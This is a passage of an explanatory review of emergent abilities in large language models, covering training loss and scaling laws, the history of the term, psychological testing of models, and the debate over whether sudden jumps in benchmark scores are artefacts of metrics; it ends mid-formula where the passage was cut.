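# Emergent behaviour in large language models: the evidence from AI and psychology, and the problem of comparing it

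## What is emergent behaviour, and why do psychologists and AI researchers both study it?

Emergent behaviour in a large language model is behaviour that nobody explicitly trained the model to show, or that appears in large models and not in smaller ones. A large language model is a program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. It is a neural network, which means it is made of many simple numerical units with adjustable connections between them. Developers first train these models to continue text, and models with no other training turned out to be able to do arithmetic, translate and write code. AI researchers have mostly asked when such abilities appear and whether anyone could have predicted them. Psychologists have asked what the abilities consist of, and have given models the tests they give people.

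### Training, loss and scale

Training begins with a very large collection of text, which software splits into tokens, units the size of a word or part of a word. During pre-training, the model receives a stretch of this text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the strengths of its internal connections, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this throughout the collection. Nobody labels the verbs or supplies the rules of addition, so the model learns grammar and arithmetic only as far as they help it predict the next token.

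Pre-training loss is the average error in these guesses, and lower is better. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p. For a text of N tokens it is the mean:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

The loss is 1.39 when the model gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, 0.69 when the probability is one half, and zero when the model is certain of it. Many researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The two measures carry the same information, as OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki notes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

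Scale is the size of a model or of its training. Developers increase it by adding parameters, text or computation. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. Parameters, text and computation usually rise together, but not always. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note that the models Chinchilla and Gopher took a similar amount of computation to train, although Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

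As scale goes up, loss goes down smoothly. Researchers call this a scaling law and usually write it as a power law, L = A × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the computation, and A and α are constants fitted to smaller training runs. If α were 0.05, a tenfold increase in computation anywhere on the curve would multiply the loss by about 0.89. According to Wei and colleagues, curves for loss have held over a range of more than ten million to one. But loss is an average over every kind of token, and three-digit sums make up a tiny part of a typical collection of text. A model could therefore go from failing these sums to solving them without visibly changing its overall loss.

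A fall in loss over calendar time differs from a scaling law. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, which is L, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Either better training methods or bigger training runs could explain the faster fall, so it neither confirms nor refutes any scaling law on its own.

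A model fresh from pre-training continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions. Post-training changes this. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training program rewards the better ones. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses reinforcement learning to teach models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants, and that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Reasoning models, which produce long intermediate steps before they answer, also learn to do so in post-training.

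The effect can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) finds that, among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about half as fast as the capability of the best models in the group, with an error range of 35 to 75 per cent. Loss is therefore only a partial guide to what a finished model will do, and isolating the effect of scale requires holding post-training constant.

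### Where the word comes from

The philosopher and amateur physiologist George Henry Lewes, in *Resultants and Emergents*, a passage from a book of 1875, separated two kinds of effect. A resultant is a sum or difference of its causes. Two forces act on a body and it moves along the diagonal between them; heat added to heat gives more heat. An emergent arises when unlike things work together, and nobody can read the contribution of each from the product. Water was one of Lewes's examples, since it resembles neither oxygen nor hydrogen. Lewes did not regard the gap in understanding as permanent. A mathematical formula might one day express the hidden process, and until then "we must regard the water as an emergent". So the label depended partly on what investigators were able to trace. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also dates the term to 1875. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in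 *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give 1877, which is two years too late.)

The slogan "More Is Different" comes from the title of a 1972 article by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. He argued that large collections of particles have properties that nobody finds by extrapolating from a few particles, and that each level of complexity needs its own research. The article does not use the word "emergence", as McKenzie observes in *Emergence* (2025); Anderson first used it in print in 1981.

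Hopfield brought the idea to neural networks in *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities* (1982). The network works as a memory. It consists of simple units, each either on or off, and stores patterns in the strengths of the connections between them. When the network starts from a fragment of one pattern, the units switch on or off separately in response to the others until the network settles into the whole pattern. No single unit holds the memory, and nobody wrote a routine for correcting errors. McKenzie puts the capacity at about 0.14 patterns per unit, so a thousand units can store about 140. Beyond that limit, the network starts to settle into states that match no stored pattern.

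### Two meanings in research on language models

Research on language models took over the word and uses it in two ways. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found that some papers mean a sudden jump in accuracy as models grow, and others mean a capacity for which nobody explicitly trained the model. (They would themselves reserve the term for cases where the network forms a new, compressed internal organisation.)

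Sharp emergence occurs when an ability is near chance level in smaller models and rises abruptly in larger ones. Wei and colleagues use this sense of emergence and picture it as a graph of performance against scale, where the curve stays flat at the level of guessing and then climbs steeply. Extrapolating from the flat part would not have predicted the climb. The scale at which the climb begins is not fixed for a given ability, since better training data may lower it.

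Untrained emergence means that a model shows a behaviour nobody explicitly trained it to show, whether the behaviour appears suddenly or gradually. Tang and Kejriwal (2024) use this sense in their review of psychological studies, *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, where a behaviour is emergent if neither the training objective nor the data was designed to produce it. In the next sentence, they cite Wei and colleagues' definition as a succinct description of emergence, as if the two definitions were equivalent.

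An ability can appear suddenly as models get larger even when developers explicitly trained the procedure behind it. For example, Nye and colleagues trained models to do eight-digit addition by writing out the intermediate steps on what they called a scratchpad. Wei and colleagues list the result among their emergent abilities because the scratchpad didn't help models below about 40 million parameters but did help larger ones. Strictly speaking, the benefit of a technique appeared at that threshold, which Wei and colleagues also count as an emergent ability.

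An older program, word2vec, is the opposite case. It turned each word into a list of numbers by learning to predict the words around it. Its makers then noticed that arithmetic on these lists produced analogies. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman", for example, gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". Nobody had trained the program on analogies or claimed that they appeared only above some critical size. Tang and Kejriwal give BERT, an early language model, as a second example. Researchers found information about word order in its lower layers and about syntax in its middle ones, an arrangement nobody had specified.

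Many reported abilities fit both definitions, including the short sums that GPT-3 (the 2020 forerunner of ChatGPT's models) could do from a few examples in its prompt. But each kind of claim needs its own evidence. To show sharp emergence, a researcher has to test a series of models of different sizes in the same way; a single impressive model is not enough. To show untrained emergence, the researcher has to know what the training contained. This has become harder since GPT-3, which was trained almost entirely to predict the next token. Developers now teach mathematics, coding and conversation on purpose and seldom publish everything they taught. When a current reasoning model solves a logic puzzle, it may be using a skill that its developers deliberately taught it.

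### What a psychological test measures

A psychological test is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for turning the responses into a score. Psychologists are interested in the score because it stands for an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion or reasoning ability. They call this attribute the construct.

Suppose an employer wants punctual staff and asks applicants to rate ten statements from 1 to 5, such as "I usually arrive early". Punctuality is the construct the questionnaire is meant to measure. Reliability is how consistently the questionnaire gives the same result across items, wordings or occasions. An applicant who scores high on Monday should also score high on Friday, and on a reworded version. Validity is how far evidence supports reading the score as a measure of punctuality. To judge it, the employer needs evidence from outside the questionnaire,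 such as when people arrive at work. Someone who always claims to be early but always comes late gets a reliable score that measures something other than punctuality, perhaps the wish to be hired. A score that changes with every rewording cannot be a good measure of a steady trait either.

Both properties need to be checked again for a language model. The model has processed many descriptions of punctual people but has never had to be on time itself, so its ratings on the employer's form might be consistent and still be unrelated to anything it does.

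### Machine psychology

*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme for treating language models as participants in psychological experiments. It starts from the abilities that emerge in these models without being trained for. In conventional machine learning, developers choose a task, train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. This works badly for models trained on much of the internet, because the test items or their answers may already be in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. The behaviour of most interest is also not the task the developers trained. For example, language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Nobody designed them to do this, and measuring next-token prediction on held-out text would not have revealed it. Because nobody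 specified such abilities in advance, researchers have to identify them by experiment, as psychologists have long done with people and animals.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network, tracing how a model's weights and internal activity produce its output. Hagendorff and colleagues see value in that work and offer several reasons for studying behaviour as well. Users encounter a model's behaviour rather than its weights, and researchers often know too little about the weights to predict what the model will do. Interpretability work also tends to simplify the model or the data, while many of the behaviours in question appear only in models with billions of parameters. Behavioural experiments can be used on large models with little change. Outsiders can also run them on commercial models whose inner workings the companies keep secret, a convenience that may well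 be the most important reason for a psychology department.

The programme is also meant to supplement benchmarks, the standard problem sets that AI researchers use to rank models. Two models can both score 70 per cent on a benchmark but fail for different reasons. A psychological experiment starts from the hypothesis that a model should show behaviour Y if it has construct X, and behaviour Z if it doesn't. The result should help researchers predict how the model will handle new material and where it will fail.

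Research on grammar gives a clear example of the method. In "I know what the lion devoured yesterday", the word "what" stands in for the missing object of "devoured", a link that linguists call a filler-gap dependency. If "that" replaces "what", the sentence becomes ungrammatical at "yesterday", because "devoured" still lacks an object. Researchers can measure how surprising a word is as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. The same quantity goes into pre-training loss. If a model has learned the dependency, "yesterday" should be much less surprising in the first sentence than in the second. But "what" might simply make all later words more probable, so the experimenter adds a control pair of sentences in which the lion devours a gazelle. In that pair, "what" should make "gazelle" more surprising than "that" does. Hagendorff and colleagues cite work by Wilcox and colleagues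 that used surprise measures in a similar way and found that language models do learn such dependencies.

A behaviour may have a cause other than the ability it seems to show, and researchers use controls to rule out other explanations. The absence of a behaviour is harder to interpret. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a given occasion, because people who understand arithmetic still make mistakes on easy sums. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter a model's performance, so one failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

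Critics object that terms such as "intuition" and "personality" come from the study of people, and that the mechanisms in a model are different. Hagendorff and colleagues accept that the mechanisms differ, but reply that psychologists also use mental terms for people without being able to point to matching activity in particular neurons, and that such terms can explain patterns that a description of the network leaves unexplained. This reply is fair when the term leads to a prediction that could fail, as in the grammar experiment, but much weaker when the term only renames a score. It is doubtful whether the reply holds for questionnaires, and Hagendorff and colleagues are cautious about them too. Because a model's reports about itself are so sensitive to the prompt, they recommend reading the results as facts about the model under a particular prompt rather than about the model in general.

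### Model and person, model and model, study and study

A score is hard to interpret on its own, and most of the disputed claims about emergent behaviour are comparisons. The most eye-catching claims compare a model with people. Tang and Kejriwal included only studies with a human baseline, which is a set of results from people on the same kind of test. Such a comparison assumes measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in every group compared. This assumption can fail if, for example, a student sees a riddle for the first time in the laboratory but the model's training data included the riddle and its solution. The two could then get the same score, the student by reasoning and the model by recall.

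Researchers compare models with one another when they claim that an ability emerges sharply, or that newer models no longer have the biases of older ones. These comparisons are easiest to interpret when the models differ only in size. GPT-4o and o3 don't meet that condition, because much of the difference between them comes from post-training. Models from different companies usually also differ in their training text and methods.

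Every review of the field also has to compare studies with one another, but researchers who ask the same question write different items, phrase the prompts differently and choose different metrics, the rules that turn a model's outputs into a score. Hagendorff and colleagues add that many studies use few prompts and pick them unsystematically. If one team reports a bias in GPT-3 and another finds none in GPT-4, the difference may come from the models, but it may just as easily come from the items or the scoring. To find out, researchers have to give both models the same items and score the answers by the same rule.

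## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow, or does the scoring make it look that way?

The first reports of sharp emergence came from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the models, tested them on sums after a few worked examples in the prompt. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got 100 per cent of two-digit additions right and 80.2 per cent of three-digit ones. The second largest, with 13 billion, solved two-digit sums about half the time and every other kind less than 10 per cent of the time. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) found a similar gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. GPT-3 models of up to 13 billion parameters scored 25 per cent, and the largest scored 43.9 per cent.

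Researchers then looked for such jumps across many tasks. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) recounts that 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-Bench). Larger models did steadily better on most tasks, but on others the score stayed near zero over a range of model sizes and then rose sharply, which the researchers called "breakthrough" behaviour.

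In 2022 Wei and colleagues combined these results with others. On a BIG-Bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers thought their model might have failed because it reads only from left to right, and suggested building one that reads in both directions. But PaLM, a Google model that also reads from left to right, rose above chance when its developers increased its size from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

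Two members of the team also sorted BIG-Bench's tasks by hand. They judged that performance had risen sharply on 25 tasks with GPT-3 or LaMDA and on another 42 with PaLM. They found no clear trend in which kinds of task showed these jumps. A fairly low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks did, which surprised them because arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples.

Accuracy on three-digit addition first became visible at 13 billion parameters, but nearly all of the improvement came between 13 billion and 175 billion. Berti and colleagues quote accuracies of 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. The GPT-3 family has no models between the last two sizes, so nobody knows the shape of the curve there.

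### Loss was already falling

Wei and colleagues checked whether the smaller models were really making no progress. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped and measured the loss on the correct answers, using the same −ln p as in pre-training. Up to about 27 billion parameters, accuracy was close to chance on all six tasks, but the loss fell steadily. As the models grew within this range, they gave the correct answers more probability, but still too little to produce them.

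The BIG-Bench researchers had seen the same thing, and Wei and colleagues suggested a possible reason. Exact match, the metric for many of these tasks, gives a point only if the model's answer is identical to the correct one. A model could therefore get steadily better at the parts of a long answer and score nothing until it got them all right at once. Wei and colleagues considered this "at best an incomplete explanation", because performance also jumped on multiple-choice tests, where the answer has no separate parts. They also could not predict from the loss curves when accuracy would rise.

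### How steady progress produces a steep curve

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a mathematical argument. They start from a family of models whose loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters, N. For illustration they use a power law, where c and α are positive constants:

loss(N) = (N/c)^(−α)

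Any other smooth decline would do. Because the loss on a token is −ln p, the probability that the model gets a single token right is

p = e^(−loss(N))

This probability also rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long (L stood for loss in the previous section, but here it is a length). Under exact match, the model scores only if every token is right. If the chance is p each time,

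accuracy ≈ p^L

Edit distance is a more forgiving metric. It counts the tokens that someone would have to change, add or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one, so lower is better. Leaving aside additions and deletions, the expected number of wrong tokens is

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same models:

| Loss per token | p | Accuracy (p^5) | Expected wrong tokens |
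|---|---|---|---|
| 1.61 | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

When p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the model makes 1.5 fewer errors per answer and its accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it again makes 1.5 fewer errors, but accuracy rises by 30 points. The last step removes only 0.75 errors per answer but adds 44 points. Errors fall with no sudden drop, but someone who saw only the accuracy column would conclude that the first two models could hardly do the task and that the ability appeared with the third. Longer answers make the effect stronger, since p^L stays near zero until p is closer to 1.

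Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one token does not change the chance of a mistake on another. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that this is untrue, but say that the approximation still gives curves like the published ones. The assumption does affect how steep the curves are. If a model always got either all five tokens right or all five wrong, then with p = 0.5 its accuracy would be 0.5 instead of 0.03, although it would still average 2.5 errors per answer.

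Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) reach a similar result from a weaker assumption in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. A model writes one token at a time, so the chance of a fully correct answer is the product of each token's chance of being right, given that all earlier tokens were right. They start from this product and assume that, as models grow, the loss on every token falls at the same rate. Their formula for the success rate has the same shape as that of Schaeffer and colleagues.

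### Hurdles and multiple-choice questions

The formula p^L cannot explain a jump on a multiple-choice question, where the answer may be a single letter. For these questions, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the jump can come from the usual metric, which gives a model 1 if it assigns the correct option more probability than any other option, and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, the score therefore rises from 0 to 1 when the probability of the correct option rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The Brier score changes gradually. With two options it is (1 − q)², where q is the probability of the correct option, and lower is better. The same change in probability moves it from 0.26 to 0.24.

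In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak illustrates how steady improvement can look sudden with the example of an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height passes one metre. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives a formal version. A hidden score z rises with scale s as z = a log s + b, and the benchmark records only whether z has passed a threshold. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, although z rises smoothly through it.

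A benchmark score is an average over many questions. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the average rises gradually as models grow, even if each question is scored as simply right or wrong. The average jumps only if models start answering many questions correctly at about the same scale, and all-or-nothing scoring does not by itself explain why they would. In the three multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together in the smaller models and diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. This suggests that the models became better at telling right options from wrong ones at about the same scale for many questions.

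### Small tests hide small accuracies

Steep metrics also need large tests. A test of 20 questions cannot produce a score between 0 and 5 per cent. In the table above, the model with p = 0.5 has a true accuracy of about 3 per cent, so it would score zero on such a test slightly more than half the time. The model with p = 0.2 answers about one question in 3,000 correctly, and would score zero nearly three times out of four even on a test of a thousand questions. On a graph, both models would probably appear at the bottom, although one is about a hundred times as accurate as the other. This is a practical worry, since one of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues analysed had only 32 questions.

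Hu and colleagues measured such low accuracies without writing more questions. Their method, PassUntil, has the model answer the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, until it has been right once or twice. The success rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts, and the model may make up to 100,000 attempts. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size. The method does not work for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses would far outnumber the correct answers that reflect ability. It can also miss very low success rates. On three of eight further tasks, one or two of the smallest models failed every time.

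### Rescoring GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models. They asked the models to multiply two two-digit numbers and to add two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they scored the outputs by exact match, accuracy jumped suddenly as the models grew, on problems whose correct answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved gradually with size. Since the outputs had not changed, the difference could come only from the metric.

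They also generated more test questions, and on this larger test every model in the family did better than chance under exact match too. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

The evidence that performance improves smoothly with scale is weaker than the evidence that the choice of metric affects the curve. Outsiders could query only four models at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Most of the rise in accuracy occurs between the two largest, which differ in size by a factor of 26. Four points can rule out some curves, but they cannot show that performance improves smoothly between those sizes. Berti and colleagues add that even the edit-distance curves are irregular for some answer lengths, and that Schaeffer and colleagues claim a qualitative match with their formula without giving error bounds or a statistical test.

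Berti and colleagues also object to how the results from the larger test were plotted. The graph has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which the step from 0.1 to 1 per cent is as tall as the step from 10 to 100 per cent. This flattens the rise in accuracy on longer answers, which goes from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent at the largest model. The criticism of the graph is fair, but a logarithmic axis is also the natural way to show that the small models' accuracies are above zero, and p^L predicts a steep rise on an ordinary axis. Both sides therefore accept that exact-match accuracy rises steeply and disagree about whether this is evidence of an abrupt change in the models.

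A similar complaint concerned the horizontal axis of the original graphs, which showed scale logarithmically. Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) by redrawing GPT-3's arithmetic results with a linear axis. The spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there, though harder to read.

### Counting jumps in BIG-Bench

If the choice of metric causes the jumps, they should appear mostly under a few metrics, whatever the task or model. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this pattern in BIG-Bench with two methods. One used breakthroughness, a score devised by the BIG-Bench researchers. It divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by the size of its median step from one model to the next. (The sign is negative if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst.) If four models score 6,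 34, 62 and 90 per cent, every step is 28 points and the breakthroughness is 84/28 = 3. If they score 5, 10, 20 and 90, the median step is 10 points and the breakthroughness is 85/10 = 8.5. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas for breakthroughness and a companion score, linearity, which divides the same difference by the root mean square of the steps. One huge step hardly affects the median but greatly increases the root mean square, so a jump gives high breakthroughness and low linearity.

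Of the 39 metrics, at most five showed possible jumps by this measure. Berti and colleagues point out that the threshold, a breakthroughness of 100, was very strict. The family that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 would fall far short. Even scores of 5, 5, 6 and 90, which most people would call a jump, would give a breakthroughness of only 85.

The other method did not depend on the threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues checked which metric was used for each of the sharp cases that Wei had annotated by hand. More than 92 per cent came from two metrics, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score. This would be weak evidence if nearly all BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, because nearly all the jumps would then fall under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores a task by several metrics, and that the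 others mostly showed no jump.

They also suggest that some jumps may be flukes. Researchers can combine at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and with so many curves, a few will look abrupt by chance. The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, but its figures multiply to 88,000, which is still a large number.

A more direct check is to rescore the model outputs behind the published jumps, which was possible only for LaMDA because BIG-Bench had released its outputs. The researchers chose tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice score and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This is good evidence for those tasks, but there were only three, and Berti and colleagues note that one, on Swahili proverbs, had not jumped under the original metric either.

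### Making jumps on purpose

In their last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues produced apparent jumps in ability where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then measured the share of photographs whose error was below a cutoff, and for suitable cutoffs this share rose sharply at a certain network size. Other networks learned to recognise handwritten characters, and their accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size. When the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right, the same kind of network seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

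Together with the derivation, these experiments show that a metric can create a jump. A steep curve of exact-match accuracy is therefore not enough to show that anything abrupt happened inside the models, and anyone who claims that it did has to rule out the metric as the cause. The experiments do not prove that the metric caused every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that some abilities may really appear abruptly while others only seem to. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic made a similar point to Quanta Magazine, adding that some jumps persist even under continuous metrics, which the next section discusses.

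### Is partial credit the right measure?

Wei's main reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that people often want exactly correct answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to show whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding the credit would be arbitrary. Benchmarks also influence research, so in Wei's view they should measure the behaviour that matters.

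Edit distance shows how arbitrary rules for partial credit can be. Quanta explains the appeal of partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, where 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. But edit distance does not measure how close two numbers are in value. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. Edit distance scores the answers 2724 and 9723 equally because each has one wrong digit, although the first is out by 7,000 and the second by 1.

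This is a serious objection to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. It weakens the argument about emergence less, because that argument requires only a score that follows the error rate per token, as edit distance does. The two sides are partly answering different questions. For a user who needs correct sums, GPT-3's small models are useless and the largest is quite useful, however performance changed between those sizes, but a researcher who wants to know whether the networks changed abruptly needs a measure that can register gradual change.

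Barak accepts the mathematics of Schaeffer and colleagues but argues that not all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, consist of a chain of steps in which one mistake can ruin the result. In such cases, the task itself requires every step to be right. Barak adds that people often cannot break a hard task into predictable parts before someone has solved it. Even if they knew exactly what loss the next model would reach, they might not know which new tasks it would be able to do.

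### Predicting the rise

These abilities were striking both because they appeared abruptly and because nobody could foresee them. A smoother metric helps with prediction only if it can be used to forecast the metric people care about. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta that the work of Schaeffer and colleagues does not explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when, so the abilities "are still unpredictable". Wei considered it an open question whether researchers could use the loss and accuracy of small models to predict the exact-match accuracy of a large one, and had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

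Hu and colleagues came close to doing so in the same year. They used PassUntil to measure the success rates of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then forecast the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, their best forecast was 5.987 per cent and the result was 5.990. In Emoji Movie, a model names a film from a string of emojis. BIG-Bench had listed this task among the breakthroughs. Two ways of fitting the data gave forecasts of 0.24 and 0.31 per cent, and the result was 0.26. These forecasts are impressive, but they cover only low success rates. A model that succeeds about once in 400 attempts, as this one did on Emoji Movie, has not yet acquired the ability in any useful sense.

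Some tasks also did not fit their formula, which predicts that −ln(accuracy) shrinks by the same factor every time the model doubles in size. On five of eight tasks with deliberately odd patterns, it shrank by increasingly large factors. Chains of reasoning steps cannot explain this. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula at its own rate, improvement on the whole chain slows down, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest ones then limit progress. They suggest instead that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. Curves based on this idea fit the data well, though Hu and colleagues call their test of it superficial.

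Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, worked with larger models, of up to 17 billion parameters, and modelled accuracy directly from training computation rather than through the loss. They found that accuracy Q on 12 common benchmarks followed −ln Q = A/C^α, where C is training computation and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero. The formula has the same shape as the one Schaeffer and colleagues derived, with computation in place of parameters. Curves fitted to smaller training runs predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation to within about 2 percentage points on average, and within 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the fits used only runs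 that were already at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method can therefore forecast how a rise in accuracy will continue, but Wei's question of when the rise will begin remains open.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is also hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model is right, but if one of them has all of the remaining 0.6, the model is wrong. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five model families. On a science exam called ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90 per cent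 of the questions. When the researchers used its probability relative to the other options, the correlation was that strong for only about 40 per cent. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score did not restore it, because that score also depends on the wrong options. A continuous metric can therefore remove a jump and still leave performance hard to predict.

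Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted performance against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the rest, it jumped, got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically or showed no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites this result in its review of the field and concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce such irregularity but do not eliminate it.

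Some of the irregularity, though, comes from how the experiments were run. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one group's scores rose and fell as its models grew, while the other's followed a smooth curve. The groups had trained their models differently and offered different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The other group's models covered a wider range, and their results did show a trend.

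## What remains of sudden change when smooth scores and many training runs are used?

Results from different research groups are hard to compare because each group trains its models in its own way. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, removed most of these differences. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same network design and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Only model size and the amount of text varied. They tested the models on 12 datasets, including trivia, reading comprehension, examinations and school mathematics, and plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of model size.

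Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss instead of model size because a small model trained on more text can outperform a larger one trained on less, as LLaMA-13B did when it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight datasets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the mathematics problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of them), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of about 9. They then rose gradually, so the graph shows a bend at that point but no jump to a high score.

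### Does the bend survive a smooth metric?

For the two exams, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability the model assigned to the correct option. This measure changes continuously, but it also started to improve only when the loss fell below about 2.2.

They also used the Brier score, where lower is better. It fell before the threshold, but this was not evidence that the models knew anything about the questions, because a model can improve its score just by spreading its probability evenly. With four options, the score is the sum of the squared errors on all four. A model that always puts its whole probability on option A scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when A is wrong, which averages 1.5 if A is correct a quarter of the time. If the model then learns to give every option a probability of one quarter, its score improves to 0.75, although it still knows nothing about the questions.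 Before the threshold, the models in the experiment did no better than 0.75.

This is a good counterexample to the idea that all-or-nothing scoring causes every abrupt change, but it covers only the exams. Du and colleagues scored the mathematics problems by exact match, so the models could have been improving slowly on those two datasets while their scores stayed flat.

Du and colleagues propose to redefine emergence accordingly. An ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They write performance, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, as

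performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as the loss falls. For models trained on a fixed amount of text, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

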